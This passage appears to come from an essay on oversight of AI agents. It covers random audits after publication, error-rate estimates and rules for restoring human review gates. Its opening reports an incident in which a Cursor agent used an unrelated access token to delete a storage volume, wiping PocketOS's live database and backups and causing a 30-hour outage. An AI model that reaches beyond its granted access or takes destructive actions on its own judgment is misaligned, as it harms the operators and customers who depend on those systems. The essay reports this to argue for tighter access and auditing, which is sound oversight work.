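An incident at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, had a similar cause but involved no attacker. On 24 April 2026, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an agent in Cursor was doing routine work in a staging environment, a separate copy of the service for testing. It hit a problem with its credentials and tried to solve it by deleting a storage volume. To do this, it used an access token from a file unrelated to its task, according to a report in the AI Incident Database.

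The deletion removed the live customer database and the backups stored with it. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. This account comes mainly from the founder. Tom's Hardware reports that the hosting provider, Railway, later restored the data, apparently in full, so early reports that it was permanently lost were wrong. Railway also extended its policy of holding deleted data for 48 hours before erasing it.

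The lasting damage at PocketOS was therefore the 30-hour outage, which restoring the database couldn't undo. Two of the safeguards people rely on for rollback had failed together, because one token could delete both the data and the backups. A backup is useful against an agent's mistake only if the agent can't delete it with the same access.

Both cases show that, in the cost comparison, *L* should include the loss from the worst thing the agent could do with everything it can reach, as well as the few cents the maintainers may assign to a wrong issue label. Removing that access is usually easier than reviewing every label. Cline now plans to limit any future automation of this kind to reading, with no shell access.

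### Auditing a sample after publication

If a team stops reviewing a class of changes, it needs another way to learn how many are wrong. It can have someone check a random sample after publication. This takes far less work than reviewing every change, and unlike the revert rate, it doesn't depend on readers' complaints.

A random sample matters because risky changes are hard to identify at merge time. *Who Finishes the Job?* compared agents' merges that later needed a fix with those that didn't, and found almost no difference in the signals visible when the project merged them. Within a project, though, a merge with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of needing a fix. A team could therefore draw most of its sample at random and add every change with unusually many commits. It should calculate the error rate separately for each group.

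The auditor should compare each statement with the software and run each command, since a quick reading would have the same weakness as the approval gate that the audit replaces. The auditor will still miss some errors. Suppose an audit of 100 edits finds two wrong ones, and a test with planted errors has shown that the auditor catches about half. The best estimate is then that 4% of the edits are wrong, but with so few errors found, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.5% to 14%.

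Small audits will probably reveal serious deterioration but often miss slight changes. If 10% of all edits are wrong, maintainers who check 20 edits a week and catch half the errors in them have a 64% chance of finding at least one error that week. If 1% are wrong, the chance is about 10%.

The best time for an audit depends on its purpose. Checking edits the next morning shortens the time that errors stay public, but by waiting a week, maintainers can learn which errors readers failed to report and so whether they can rely on readers. A project could do most of its checks early and leave a few for later.

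After an incident, checking a sample isn't enough. Cline checked every release it had published through four distribution channels between 21 December and 17 February. For npm, it compared each package file by file with the source code it should have come from. It found no other unauthorised release. Such an audit is possible only if the organisation has a record connecting each published version to its source, so a team should start keeping one before it removes a gate.

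### When to restore a gate

The comparison also shows that review before publication is worthwhile when the error rate, *p*, is greater than *c*/(*dL*). For the wrong installation command, this is 5/(0.5 × 910), or about 1.1%. If audits suggest that more than 1.1% of the agent's edits contain a wrong command, the maintainers should go back to reviewing pages with commands before publication.

They shouldn't wait for an audit in every case. It is better to write down in advance which events restore the gate at once:

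- An error has caused harm that a revert couldn't remove.
- The agent has a new model, new instructions or more access, so its earlier record may no longer apply.
- The project has lost its way of noticing errors, for example because the check that runs the manual's commands has stopped working.
- A rehearsal of the rollback has failed.

Any single maintainer should be able to restore the gate, because an unnecessary review takes only a few minutes per edit. Removing it again should require some evidence and the agreement of several people. The restored gate can also be narrower than the old one. If all the recent errors were in installation commands, the maintainers can review only the pages with such commands and keep publishing the rest immediately.

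To be reasonably sure that the error rate is below the 1.1% limit, the maintainers would need about 550 edits in a row with no known error. After *n* such edits, the upper bound on the error rate is 3/*n*, which doubles to about 6/*n* if the reviewer catches only half of the errors. Meta's RACER agent makes 550 changes in less than two days. The backup project's agent makes one a night, so it would need about a year and a half, and its model would probably change at least once in that time.

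A small project therefore can't wait for its agent to earn trust through a clean record. It would do better to make errors rarer or cheaper. If a program ran every command in the manual and caught 95% of the wrong ones, human review of the commands would be worth about 46 cents per edit, and the maintainers could skip it from the first night.
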